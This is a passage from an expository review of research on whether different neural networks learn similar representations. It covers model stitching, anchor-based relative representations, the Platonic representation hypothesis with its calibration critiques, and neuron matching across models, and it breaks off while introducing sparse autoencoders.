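Smith and colleagues favour the explanation that all these representations are well clustered. Suppose that the colour network represents red patches near (1, 0, 0), green ones near (0, 1, 0) and blue ones near (0, 0, 1), and the digit network represents zeros, ones and twos near three other points, t₀, t₁ and t₂. The matrix with columns t₀, t₁ and t₂ moves each colour cluster onto a digit cluster, and the labels used to train the map determine which colour goes to which digit. The map can do this regardless of what produced the clusters. Smith and colleagues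 even stitched a network to itself so that it classified every 7 as an 8. When they added more noise to the random clusters, making them overlap, accuracy fell, as this explanation predicts.

The control with an untrained network doesn't answer the objection. An untrained network doesn't sort images into separate classes, so it fails to stitch whether stitching depends on shared information or only on clustering. Results from Smith and colleagues also weaken the argument that stitching can show one representation to be better than another. Stitching the colour network into the shape network raised accuracy, and so did the reverse at some layers, but the two can't each be better than the other. Stitching a network to itself raised accuracy too, so part of the gain came from the stitching map.

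A successful stitch therefore shows that one network can use another's representation for a particular task, but not that the two networks have learned the same properties of the inputs. The test is still informative, because some representations fail it. The clustered noise reached less than 5% accuracy at the first two cuts of the ImageNet network, though Smith and colleagues trained the maps only briefly and think longer training might have helped. The classes are also hard to separate in the early layers of an image network, so clustering by class probably can't explain why Lenc and Vedaldi found those layers so interchangeable.

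A failed stitch is also ambiguous, because a good map may exist that training didn't find. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026), Mai, Zhang and colleagues stitched DINOv2, a large network trained only on images, into SigLIP2, which was trained on images with text. With the usual training and a cut after the second of 24 layers, the combination classified 25.1% of test images correctly. When they first trained the map to reproduce SigLIP2's final output and then trained it on the task, accuracy was 51.7%. Their map was a small two-layer network, which is more powerful than a linear map, so as a control they also inserted the same kind of map into each network alone. The stitched networks did better than these controls. Mai and colleagues take this to suggest that the two networks have complementary strengths, which would mean that their representations are compatible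 but not the same.

### A stricter test

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, accept the objection and change the test. They start with a photograph, for example of a cat, and an image of random noise. They adjust the noise until the first network represents it almost exactly as it represents the photograph. They then train the map on many such images, using the second network's responses to them as the target, and test the combination on ordinary photographs.

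If both networks rely on the same properties, the second network should respond to the adjusted noise much as it does to the cat. But suppose the first network recognises cats by the colour of a single pixel. The adjusted noise then needs to match the photograph only at that pixel. A second network that relies on the animal's shape will respond to the noise in a way unrelated to its response to the cat, and training the map will produce nothing useful.

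Athanasiadis and colleagues tried this with a network trained on pictures in which the colour of added pixels revealed the category. Ordinary stitching into a normal network gave high agreement at deep layers, but on the stricter test agreement fell quickly to chance. Across four kinds of first network, agreement also fell more sharply the more the first network's training differed from the second's. Networks trained to withstand deliberately misleading changes to images were more similar to each other than normal networks were. The stricter test can therefore separate cases that look alike under ordinary stitching. However, Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they note that there is no independent standard of functional similarity to check the results against.

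### Stitching with anchors

In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) do without a trained map. They choose a fixed set of inputs, called anchors, and describe every other input by its similarity to each of them:

r(x) = (sim(x, a₁), sim(x, a₂), …, sim(x, aₘ))

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so rotation and uniform scaling don't change it. With the cat and the truck from the first section as anchors, the dog becomes (0.96, 0.28) in both network A and network B. A classifier trained on A's relative representations could therefore use B's directly. Network C would give (0.28, 0.96) for the dog, so the same classifier might label the dog a truck.

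The method also works across languages if the anchors are translations of the same sentences. Moschella and colleagues trained a classifier to judge whether English product reviews were positive, and then gave it reviews encoded by separate Spanish, French and Japanese models. They also exchanged the encoders of two image networks. The scores below combine precision and recall, with 100 as the best possible:

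| Task and new encoder | Original encoder, with anchors | New encoder, without anchors | New encoder, with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, Spanish | 90.1 | 43.7 | 82.8 |
| Reviews, French | 90.1 | 54.4 | 78.5 |
| Reviews, Japanese | 90.1 | 48.7 | 65.7 |
| Images, 20 broad categories | 91.9 | 6.2 | 81.4 |
| Images, 1,000 categories | 78.9 | 0.1 | 44.7 |

With anchors, the exchange lowered the image classifier's score by about 10 points on broad categories and 34 points on the 1,000 finer ones. This suggests that the two networks' representations are more alike in broad groups than in detail, though the choice and number of anchors also affect the scores. Two sets of English word vectors showed a similar pattern. With 300 anchors, the average cosine between the two descriptions of a word rose from about 0.01 to 0.86, but the overlap between the two lists of a word's nearest neighbours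 was only 0.34 to 0.39.

Moschella and colleagues also trained about 2,000 networks to classify the items in a graph. The more accurate networks tended to have relative representations closer to those of a good reference network, as we would expect if networks converge, but all of them had learned from the same graph.

In ordinary stitching, a trained map can send red patches to whichever digit the labels require. Anchors prevent this because the same input serves as an anchor in both networks. But if every 7 in the data is red, a network that relies on colour and one that relies on shape can still give similar relative representations. Only inputs that separate colour from shape would reveal the difference.

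### From images to a language model

In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) connected image networks to GPT-J, a language model that had learned only from text. They froze an image network and GPT-J and trained one linear map between them, which turns image features into vectors that enter GPT-J where word vectors normally go. They trained the map on captioned photographs so that GPT-J would produce the captions.

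An image encoder and a language model, joined by a trained linear map, could describe new photographs and answer questions about them. The results were competitive with those of systems that also retrain both networks. A linear map can't supply knowledge of how to describe a scene, so the language model must already have that knowledge in a form that image features can reach. Captions also vary far more than ten class labels do, so the success is harder to explain as a rearrangement of a few clusters.

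How well the connection worked depended on how the image encoder had been trained. Merullo and colleagues compared an encoder trained on images with descriptions (CLIP), one trained on images with category labels, and one trained on images alone (BEiT). All three conveyed visual properties, such as whether an animal was large or small, about equally well. The two trained with descriptions or labels were better at conveying the animal's category, such as hippo or elephant, and did significantly better at captioning images and answering questions about them. Some of the fit between vision and language therefore came from the language used to train the vision network.

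### Translation without paired examples

Stitching, anchors and captions all use pairs: the same input in both networks, a sentence and its translation, or a photograph and its description. If two representations have the same geometry, we should be able to match them without any pairs. Suppose a vision model gives cat and dog a similarity of 0.96, cat and truck 0, and dog and truck 0.28. A language model represents three unlabelled words, p, q and r, with similarities of 0.1 for p and q, 0.3 for p and r, and 0.9 for q and r. The only assignment that fits well is p as the truck, q as the cat and r as the dog. If the truck were equally similar to the cat and the dog, we couldn't tell which of q and r was the cat.

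Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, applied this idea to text embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to whole passages. They took vectors that two models had computed from different texts and trained a network to translate between them through a shared space. They trained it to produce vectors that resemble the target model's own, to recover the original vector when translating there and back, and to preserve the similarities between passages. The translated vectors had high cosine similarity to those the target model would produce for the same texts, even when the two models differed in design, size and training data. They also kept enough content that someone with only a database of vectors could infer sensitive information about the documents.

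This is stronger evidence of shared geometry than a successful stitch, because no labels or paired examples determine where each vector should go. Jha and colleagues describe their shared space as the universal structure that the Platonic hypothesis conjectures. But both models in each pair encode text, so the result doesn't show that image models share this structure.

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) tried the harder case in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, where they matched images to words without pairs. They represent each category once by its images and once by text, and compute the distances between categories in each model. They then look for the assignment π that makes the two tables agree best:

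min over π of Σᵢⱼ (D_image(i, j) − D_text(π(i), π(j)))²

This is a quadratic assignment problem, and it quickly becomes harder as the number of categories grows. Ten categories allow about 3.6 million assignments, and 100 allow about 10¹⁵⁸. Schnaus and colleagues developed a faster approximate method and tested many pairs of models on CIFAR-10, CINIC-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, which have between 10 and 100 categories. They found correct or largely correct matches for many small problems, and they built a classifier that named images better than chance without using any images paired with words.

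For some of the small problems, Schnaus and colleagues chose the categories with a method they developed to find sets that were likely to match, rather than at random. This method favours categories whose distances from one another are distinctive and similar in both models. The datasets contain images of everyday objects and animals already sorted into named categories, so each group of images corresponds to a word. Matching individual photographs to free descriptions, with no categories given in advance, would be a much harder test of whether vision and language share a geometry.

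## Do vision and language models grow more alike as they improve?

A match between image categories and words shows that a vision model and a language model are similar, but not that stronger models are more similar than weaker ones. Huh and colleagues tested the second claim in two experiments, one comparing vision models with each other and one comparing them with language models. Other researchers have since re-examined the vision-language comparison, and they disagree about what is converging.

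### The original experiments

The first experiment covered 78 vision models. Seventeen were vision transformers of various sizes, trained to classify labelled photographs, fill in hidden parts of pictures, or match pictures with altered copies or captions. Sixty were convolutional networks trained without labels, many on artificial images, and one network was untrained.

To measure each model's capability, Huh and colleagues trained linear classifiers on its representation for the 19 tasks of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark. They counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best performance among all 78 models. They grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and averaged the mutual kNN scores within each group, computed on 1,000 photographs from Places with k = 10. Models that solved more tasks had more similar representations.

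The groups differed in training data as well as capability. Many of the convolutional networks had been trained on different sets of artificial images, and the weaker models' representations may have differed partly for that reason.

In the second experiment, the researchers gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and their captions to language models from the BLOOMZ, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. For each picture, they took the summary vector from every layer of a vision transformer. For each caption, they averaged the language model's vectors for the words and word fragments. They calculated mutual kNN with k = 10 for every combination of a vision layer and a language layer, and kept the highest score.

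Alignment between vision and language models rose roughly linearly with how well the language model predicted ordinary text. Better vision models also aligned more closely with the language models. CLIP, which was trained on images with captions, had the highest alignment, which fell after further training to classify ImageNet pictures. Language models' alignment with the vision model DINOv2 also rose with their scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and less regularly with their scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

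The scores were low, reaching only 0.16 out of a possible 1. At that score, a picture and its caption shared on average 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours. Random pairing would give 10/1,023, or about 0.01, so the highest score was about 16 times what chance would produce. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or a sign of major differences.

The gap may exist partly because a short caption leaves out most of what a picture contains. Huh and colleagues tested this by having a language model shorten very detailed descriptions of photographs to various lengths. Alignment was higher when the captions were more detailed. They suggested that the information shared by two models' inputs and the capacity of each model limit how closely the models can align, but said this limit might or might not matter in practice.

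The choice of measure also mattered. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same modality. They then used a version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both representations. The fewer neighbours they included, the clearer the trend became. They argued that CKA is too strict for their purpose, because it may not matter exactly how similar a model's representations of an orange and Bill Gates are. This is reasonable, but they settled on their measure after finding little with CKA, so independent checks are especially valuable.

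### How larger networks can get higher scores by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways a similarity score can rise with network size even if the networks are no more alike. It calls these the width confounder and the depth confounder.

The width confounder affects CKA and related measures. Suppose two networks represent the same n inputs, but their representations are completely independent. The networks have d_X and d_Y neurons, and within each network the neurons are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. The numerator of CKA adds up the squared covariances between every neuron of one network and every neuron of the other. The true covariances are all zero, but an estimate from n inputs is never exactly zero. Its average square is 1/(n − 1), and there are d_X × d_Y pairs of neurons, so the expected total is

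E‖C‖²_F = d_X d_Y / (n − 1)

where C is the table of estimated covariances. CKA divides this total by the size of each network's own covariance table. If both networks have width d and their activations follow a normal distribution, taking the average of the numerator and of the denominator gives

chance CKA ≈ d / (n + d)

For small d, this is close to d/n, the rate that Gröger and colleagues derive. In the Wikipedia experiment, the widths ranged from 0.19 to 8 times the number of inputs. Two unrelated networks of the smallest width would have a CKA of about 0.16, and two of the largest about 0.89. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which lowers these values, but the chance score still grows with width.

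This happens because independent vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles to one another. A wide network with random activations therefore represents each input as similar only to itself. Any two such networks have nearly the same kernel, so their CKA is high even though neither contains any information about the other. Gröger and colleagues also prove, for an idealised case, that the CKA of two networks that share only part of their signal approaches 1 as width grows. Increasing width can therefore look like convergence in related networks too.

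Mutual kNN avoids this problem because width doesn't affect its chance score, k/(n − 1), which is the probability that an input's neighbour in one network is also among its k neighbours in the other.

The depth confounder comes from searching for the best pair of layers. A vision model with 12 layers and a language model with 24 have 288 pairs to choose from, while models with 40 and 80 layers have 3,200. Suppose each pair independently had a 1% probability of passing some high score by luck. The best of 10 pairs would pass it about 10% of the time, and the best of 300 about 95% of the time. More generally, if chance scores have mean μ and a typical spread σ, the expected maximum over M pairs is at most

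μ + Cσ√(log M)

for some constant C. This bound holds even if the pairs aren't independent. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the actual inflation is smaller than with independent pairs, but it still tends to grow with depth. When Gröger and colleagues compared simulated models made of random numbers, the highest CKA was clearly larger for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

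Larger language models are usually both wider and deeper, so both effects raise their uncorrected CKA scores.

### Null calibration

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues compare each score with the scores that the same two models get when the captions no longer belong to the pictures. They call this null calibration. For a vision model and a language model, it works as follows:

1. Calculate the similarity of every pair of layers and keep the highest score, T.
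2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture is paired with a random caption. Use the same shuffle for all layers, recalculate every score and again keep the highest.
3. Repeat step 2 many times, for example 200.
4. Sort T together with the 200 shuffled scores, and take as the threshold τ the value that is 95% of the way up the list, which here is the 191st of 201.
5. Rescale the original score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score remains 1:

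calibrated score = max((T − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

Suppose two small models have a CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50, and two large models have a CKA of 0.75 with a threshold of 0.70. The uncorrected score is higher for the large models, but the calibrated score falls from 0.20 to 0.17 because nearly all of the large models' similarity would also appear with the wrong captions.

Shuffling changes only the pairing, so each shuffled score comes from networks with the same width, depth and distribution of activations. Repeating the search for the best layers in step 2 is essential, because when Gröger and colleagues instead calibrated each pair of layers separately and then took the highest result, scores still rose with depth.

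They tested the method on artificial data. For unrelated representations, it found similarity in no more than about 5% of cases, as intended, and it still detected a shared signal when they added one. For CKA, it gave nearly the same results as an existing mathematical correction. The guarantee depends on the pairs of inputs being interchangeable. If the data contain groups of related items, such as several photographs of the same building, the shuffling has to account for those groups.

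### What calibration does to the trend

Gröger and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia experiment with 12 language models and 17 vision models, which gave 204 pairs. For each measure, they correlated the alignment scores with the ranking of the language models by capability:

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
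| Mutual kNN | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKA restricted to nearest neighbours | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

The correlation for CKA fell by almost half, to 0.45, and Gröger and colleagues found no systematic increase with model size in the calibrated scores. Some relation with capability may remain, but it is much weaker. The correlation for mutual kNN hardly changed.

They also used a version of CKA that depends mainly on the distances between nearby inputs, and found no alignment after calibration. The models grew more alike in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours were.

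Based on these results, Gröger and colleagues proposed the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhood relationships. The name refers to Plato's student Aristotle, whose *Categories* discusses relations between things. They present the hypothesis as a weaker refinement of the Platonic one, because networks can agree on neighbours without agreeing on the whole geometry.

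The correction only slightly weakens the original evidence, because Huh and colleagues had already found CKA unconvincing and relied on mutual kNN. But it undermines later claims of convergence that rest on uncorrected CKA scores from networks of different sizes.

Calibration also tests only whether the real pairing produces more agreement than random pairing. A vision model and a language model that could only distinguish animals from buildings would pass this test easily. A calibrated score above zero therefore shows that two models share some structure, but not how detailed that structure is.

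### Neighbours in a larger collection

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that mutual kNN on 1,024 pictures can detect only coarse agreement. A small random sample from Wikipedia contains few cars, so the nearest neighbours of a car photograph will probably be whatever vehicles there are, in both the vision model and the language model. A collection of a million pictures contains many cars. The nearest neighbours in the vision model may then be cars photographed from the same angle, while those in the language model may be cars whose captions mention the same make, so the two sets differ even though both are sensible.

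To test this, Koepke and colleagues kept the same 1,024 pictures as queries and searched for their neighbours in increasingly large collections, using DINOv2 for the images and a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model for the captions. As the collection grew from the original 1,024 items to 15 million, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1. Most of the remaining matches they inspected in the large collections were near-duplicates that their filters had missed, such as the same picture cropped slightly differently.

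The score expected by chance also falls as the collection grows. With 15 million items and k = 10, it is less than one in a million, so a score of 0.008 is still more than 10,000 times chance. Koepke and colleagues reply that beating chance isn't enough for convergence. Two identical representations would have the same neighbours in a collection of any size.

They therefore compared models that receive the same kind of input. As the collection grew to a million, the score with k = 1 stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 for two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes, and between 0.35 and 0.45 for two DINOv2 models. Comparing models from the same family favors agreement, because they have similar designs and training data. But the agreement between DINOv2 and CLIP, which were trained in different ways, was also much more stable than the agreement between images and text. So enlarging the collection does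 not cause the same drop for every pair of models.

Koepke and colleagues also ruled out several other explanations. The drop remained when they searched again for the best layers at each size, and when they used larger models or models from other families. It also remained when they had a Gemini model write new captions of nearly 500 words each for a million pictures. The longer captions raised the scores but didn't prevent the drop.

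However, agreement stayed about the same at every collection size when the number of neighbours, k, was set to 1% of the collection. This is roughly the proportion that ten neighbours make up in a collection of 1,024, and in a collection of a million pictures it comes to 10,000 neighbours. In the collection of a million, stronger language models agreed noticeably more with DINOv2 at k = 10,000, but not at k = 10.

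Gröger and colleagues also defined "local" neighbourhoods as ten pictures out of 1,024, so by this argument their results measured agreement about broad groups of pictures. The neighbours were close relative to the rest of a small sample, and might not be close neighbours in a larger one.

### When several captions fit one picture

Mutual kNN can also fall without any loss of shared structure. It relies on a one-to-one match between images and captions, which is rare outside a prepared dataset. In the Wikipedia data, about a quarter of the images had more than one caption before duplicates were removed.

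Koepke and colleagues examined this using a dataset with 12 generated images for each text prompt. As they added images, each image's nearest neighbours were increasingly others made from the same prompt. The text model had only one copy of each prompt, so each prompt's nearest neighbours were other prompts. Mutual kNN at k = 10 therefore fell from 0.119 to 0.012. The overall structure that the models shared barely changed, with CKA staying between 0.63 and 0.66 and RSA between 0.56 and 0.59.

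They treat this as a limitation of the measure. It may also explain part of the fall in large collections. A million pictures include many that a given caption fits almost equally well, and the researchers removed only captions with identical wording. With hundreds of near-equivalent captions to choose from, the language model's ten nearest neighbours may be almost arbitrary relative to the vision model's. The comparison between two language models doesn't settle this, because both read the same captions.

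### How much detail do the models share?

Koepke and colleagues therefore also used CKA and RSA, which don't depend on a fixed number of neighbours, and calibrated them by shuffling. They had Gemini describe pictures from ImageNet in anywhere from under 15 words to over 1,000. As a reference, they measured how well two vision models agree when given the same pictures. Agreement between vision and language models reached 83–92% of this level in CKA but only 51–58% in RSA.

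The two measures give different results because CKA depends mostly on the largest directions of variation, while this version of RSA compares the order of all the distances. To see where the representations agreed, the researchers kept only the largest principal components of each one, then gradually added the smaller ones. The RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.75 with three components to 0.55 with all of them, while CKA fell by only 0.01.

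Two vision models agreed about as well when compared on all components as on only the largest few, and so did two language models. The smaller components therefore contain structure rather than just noise. Models of the same kind share that structure, but models of the other kind organise it differently.

It is less clear that the disagreement is mainly about fine detail within categories. When Koepke and colleagues calculated RSA within each ImageNet category, the agreement between vision and language models was 77–85% of the agreement between vision models, compared with 51–58% for all pictures together. For the average positions of the categories, RSA was 0.79 between vision and language models and 0.94 between the least similar pair of vision models. Vision and language models thus differ somewhat even in how they arrange the categories, and they share a fair amount of the order within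 each category. The evidence that they disagree about the finest distinctions comes mostly from the large collections.

The captions also tested the cap that Huh and colleagues had proposed. Longer captions increased alignment at first, as in the original experiment, but alignment stopped rising at around 100 to 250 words, when it was still well below the agreement between two vision models. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap comes from how the models organise information, not just from missing information. They compare the models to animals with different Umwelten, or perceptual worlds.

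Missing information may still explain part of the gap. A 1,000-word description contains much less than the picture, and a captioning model might leave out the same visual details at any length. But the plateau shows that making such captions longer won't close the gap.

Poor captions may also have lowered the scores in the other studies. With the original Wikipedia captions, the RSA between even two language models from different families was only 0.75. As the researchers replaced these captions with increasingly long Gemini descriptions, the RSA between vision and language rose from 0.48 to 0.64 and CKA from 0.66 to 0.82. The models could therefore probably reach higher calibrated scores than those Gröger and colleagues reported for the original captions.

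### Newer language models

A trend among older models should continue in newer ones if capability really drives alignment. Koepke and colleagues fitted a straight line to 19 language models from the original study, using each model's score on a benchmark to predict its mutual kNN alignment with DINOv2. They then checked how well the line predicted the alignment of 36 other models, most of them more recent. They measured this with

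R² = 1 − (squared errors of the line) / (squared errors of the average)

Here "the average" means predicting the newer models' average alignment for every one of them. An R² of 1 is a perfect prediction, and a negative value means that the line does worse than the average. The figures below are means over four sizes of DINOv2:

| Benchmark | What it tests | R², original models | R², newer models |
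|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | predicting text | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag | common sense | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| ARC | science questions | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU | general knowledge | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 | logical reasoning | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | mathematics | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The trend partly continued on Wikitext and HellaSwag, but not on the four tests of knowledge and reasoning. Models that did better than the best original model on those four tests did not have higher alignment, and alignment appeared to level off.

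Many newer models have received extra training to follow instructions or reason step by step, which might have moved their representations away from those of vision models. Koepke and colleagues therefore tested 25 recent models without this training. The line failed for these on all six benchmarks, with an R² of −0.27 on Wikitext, −0.23 on HellaSwag and between −1.34 and −5.11 on the others. The partial success on Wikitext and HellaSwag therefore looks fragile, since it depends on which newer models one includes. The line also failed on all six benchmarks with calibrated CKA and RSA.

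R² can be negative if alignment has stopped rising, or if it is still rising but more slowly than before. For CKA and RSA, the researchers also fitted flexible curves, which flattened over the range of the newer models. That supports a plateau, at least for those measures.

The plateau may have occurred because developers improved mathematics and logic with training that teaches a model little about the things that appear in Wikipedia pictures. Benchmark scores could then rise while the relevant part of the representation stayed the same. The vision model could also be limiting the alignment scores. All the comparisons used DINOv2, and although the plateau appeared with each of its four sizes, Koepke and colleagues left improving the vision and language models together for future work. The newest language models they tested date from 2025, so the results don't cover the strongest models of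 2026.

### Relations and distances

Coarse agreement doesn't explain why calibration affected the measures so differently. If CKA and mutual kNN both measured broad groupings in the sample of 1,024, we might expect both trends to survive calibration or both to disappear. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the results differed because mutual kNN measures relations, while CKA also depends on distances. Gröger and colleagues had compared local relations with global similarities, so their measures differed in scale as well as in their dependence on distances.

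To separate the two, You and colleagues used a global measure that ignores distances. It compares two minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. One can build it by going through the pairs from closest to farthest and linking each pair unless earlier links already connect them. A tree for n inputs has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of these links that the two trees have in common.

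For example, suppose a vision model links cat with dog, truck with bus, and dog with bus. A language model links cat with dog, truck with bus, and cat with truck. The models share two of their three links, so the score is 0.67, regardless of how long the links are.

You et al. applied this measure to the same 1,024 Wikipedia pairs and 204 pairs of models. After null calibration, every model pair shared more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally rose with model size. The tree and mutual kNN scores had a rank correlation of 0.968.

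The researchers then added a requirement that the distances agree. They rescaled the distances in each model and gave every shared link the weight

w = exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ)

where D_X and D_Y are the link's lengths in the two models. A smaller τ, which here is a setting and not the threshold from null calibration, makes the requirement stricter. The table compares the weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10% with the share of the original scores that remained:

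| τ | Weight if lengths differ by 10% | Mutual kNN remaining | Tree overlap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores had to fall as the requirement became stricter, because every mismatch reduces the weight. More informatively, the increase in scores with model capability also became weaker, for both neighbours and trees. Better models agreed more about which inputs belong together, but their agreement about exact distances improved much less. You and colleagues found a similar result when they replaced straight-line distance with one that takes the local shape of the data into account.

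This is good evidence for the distinction between relations and distances, but weaker evidence that the agreement is global. An input's link to its nearest neighbour is always part of the minimum spanning tree. Each link can connect at most two inputs to their nearest neighbours, so at least half of the links in any tree are nearest-neighbour links. A high correlation between tree overlap and mutual kNN is therefore not surprising. The remaining links connect separate groups, but a single overlap score doesn't show how much they contribute.

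The experiment also has the same limitation as the earlier ones, since 1,024 pictures are too few to show whether the models agree about fine distinctions. Answering the objection from Koepke and colleagues would require comparing the trees in a much larger collection.

### Video and sound

Similar patterns appear for video. Gröger and colleagues compared language models with four sizes of VideoMAE, a network trained on video. Calibrated CKA showed no trend. Mutual kNN rose with the language model's capability, but only for the two larger video networks, which suggests that a weak network on one side can limit agreement. In tests of 143 pairs of video and text models, You and colleagues again found a trend that weakened as they required closer agreement on distances.

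Koepke and colleagues found that alignment at fixed k also fell for video and sound as they enlarged the collections to 100,000 items. Even in small collections, alignment for video rose only slightly as the language model became more capable, and alignment for sound did not rise at all. They suggest that the sound captions were too short, which would limit alignment however good the language model was.

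### Which trend remains

The best-supported trend is that the better a language model predicts text, the more its broad neighbourhoods overlap with those of vision models. This trend remains after correcting for width and depth, and it also appears in a collection of a million pictures if a neighbourhood includes the nearest 1%. The evidence that distances become more alike is much weaker, and the increase in overlap among the ten nearest neighbours largely disappears in a large collection.

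Even the broad trend may stop short of full agreement. It is clearest in the models that Huh and colleagues studied, and newer models follow it only on some benchmarks. If alignment has levelled off, then networks trained on images and networks trained on text have learned roughly similar arrangements of the things in Wikipedia's pictures, and better language models alone aren't making those arrangements more similar. For the Platonic hypothesis to hold, alignment would have to rise again, perhaps with better vision models or richer descriptions, because a shared model of reality should include more than which things are broadly similar.

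## Do different networks learn the same individual features?

Two networks can represent the same inputs as similar without sharing any features. A feature is a property of inputs that one neuron, or one direction in a representation, responds to. Feature universality is the claim that different networks learn the same features. It is a stronger claim than any about whole kernels, because rotating a representation changes its neurons but not its kernel.

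Suppose two networks with two neurons each represent four photographs as follows:

| Photograph | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| animal indoors | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
| animal outdoors | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| vehicle outdoors | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) |
| vehicle indoors | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |

B's vectors are A's vectors rotated by 45 degrees, so the kernels are identical and CKA is 1. A's first neuron separates animals from vehicles, and its second separates outdoors from indoors. Neither of B's neurons makes either of these distinctions. B's first neuron is high for animals indoors, low for vehicles outdoors and zero for the rest. No neuron in A has a correlation above 0.71 with any neuron in B.

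There is still some reason to expect neurons to match, because most networks apply a simple function to each neuron separately, such as one that turns negative values into zero. Rotating the activations before this step changes the result, so training may favour some directions over others.

### Curve detectors and the universality claim

In *Zoom In* (2020), an essay on reverse-engineering image classifiers, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed that different models form similar features, and similar circuits of connected neurons that compute them. Their examples came from the early layers of vision networks, where edge detectors are very common. They had also found curve detectors, which respond to curved lines at a particular angle, in several networks with different designs. They described this evidence as anecdotal.

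Edges and curves are also the easiest case for convergence. Almost any efficient code for small patches of a photograph needs something like an edge detector, so networks could all learn edge detectors and still use different features to represent animals or buildings.

### Matching neurons automatically

Yixuan Li and colleagues had already run a more systematic test in *Convergent Learning* (2015). They trained copies of one image classifier from different random starting points and looked for neurons with correlated activations. Only some neurons had a counterpart in every copy. Groups of neurons in different copies often spanned the same small subspace even when the individual neurons didn't match, as in the table above.

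Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 language models trained from different random starting points and found that only 1–5% of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs across the models (*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, 2024).

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) extended the search to vision models with different designs and tasks. The researchers produced 1,600 images with a generative network and compared its neurons with those of other models on the same images. They kept a pair only if each neuron was among the other's five closest matches. Some matched neurons corresponded to edges and others to concepts such as "face".

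Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, tested whether such matches increase with model size, using language models with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters. They gave models from different families the same 10 million tokens (words and word fragments) and correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other. Two neurons counted as a match if each was the other's most correlated neuron. They also compared image generators with other vision models, at sizes up to 5 billion parameters.

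In both domains the number of matches followed a power law:

matches = c · N^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7

Here N is the number of neurons. The largest language models had about 50 times as many neurons as the smallest. With α = 0.6, they would have about ten times as many matches, but the matched share of their neurons would be only a fifth as large. Untrained networks produced few matches and no trend, so the growth isn't merely a result of having more neurons to choose from.

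Larger models therefore have more neurons in common, while a growing majority of their neurons have no counterpart. Dravid and colleagues explain both trends with a model in which features compete for neurons. The r-th most important feature has importance w_r, which is proportional to r^(−β) with β > 1. A network can give each feature some isolation s_r, meaning how far one neuron responds to that feature and to little else. The network maximises

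Σ w_r log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that making a feature cleaner brings less and less benefit. At the optimum, the last bit of isolation is equally valuable for every feature that receives any, which gives

s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for r < r₀, and 0 for all other features

The cutoff r₀ grows in proportion to N^(1/β), and so does the number of features clean enough to match across networks. The measured exponents correspond to β between about 1.4 and 2. Features beyond the cutoff share neurons in combinations that differ from network to network.

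The model also predicts that matched neurons should become more selective as networks grow. In one series of vision models, Dravid and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge whether the images that most activated a neuron had a single theme. As the models grew, the share of neurons with a single theme rose among matched neurons and fell among the others. In a language model, one matched neuron picked out JavaScript from a collection of code in several languages with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. An unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09.

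However, the model assumes that networks trained on the same data share one ranked list of features, so although it can explain why the number of matches grows as it does, it is not independent evidence for a shared list. The model does show how neurons could fail to match even when two networks learn the same features, because each network could mix those features differently.

### Separating mixed features

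Researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate features that share neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites another network's activations x as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The list z has one entry per feature. TopK, the most common design in these studies, keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and b and c are learned offsets. Training brings the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to x. For a layer with 512 neurons, the dictionary might hold 8,192 directions, with 64 active for any one token.

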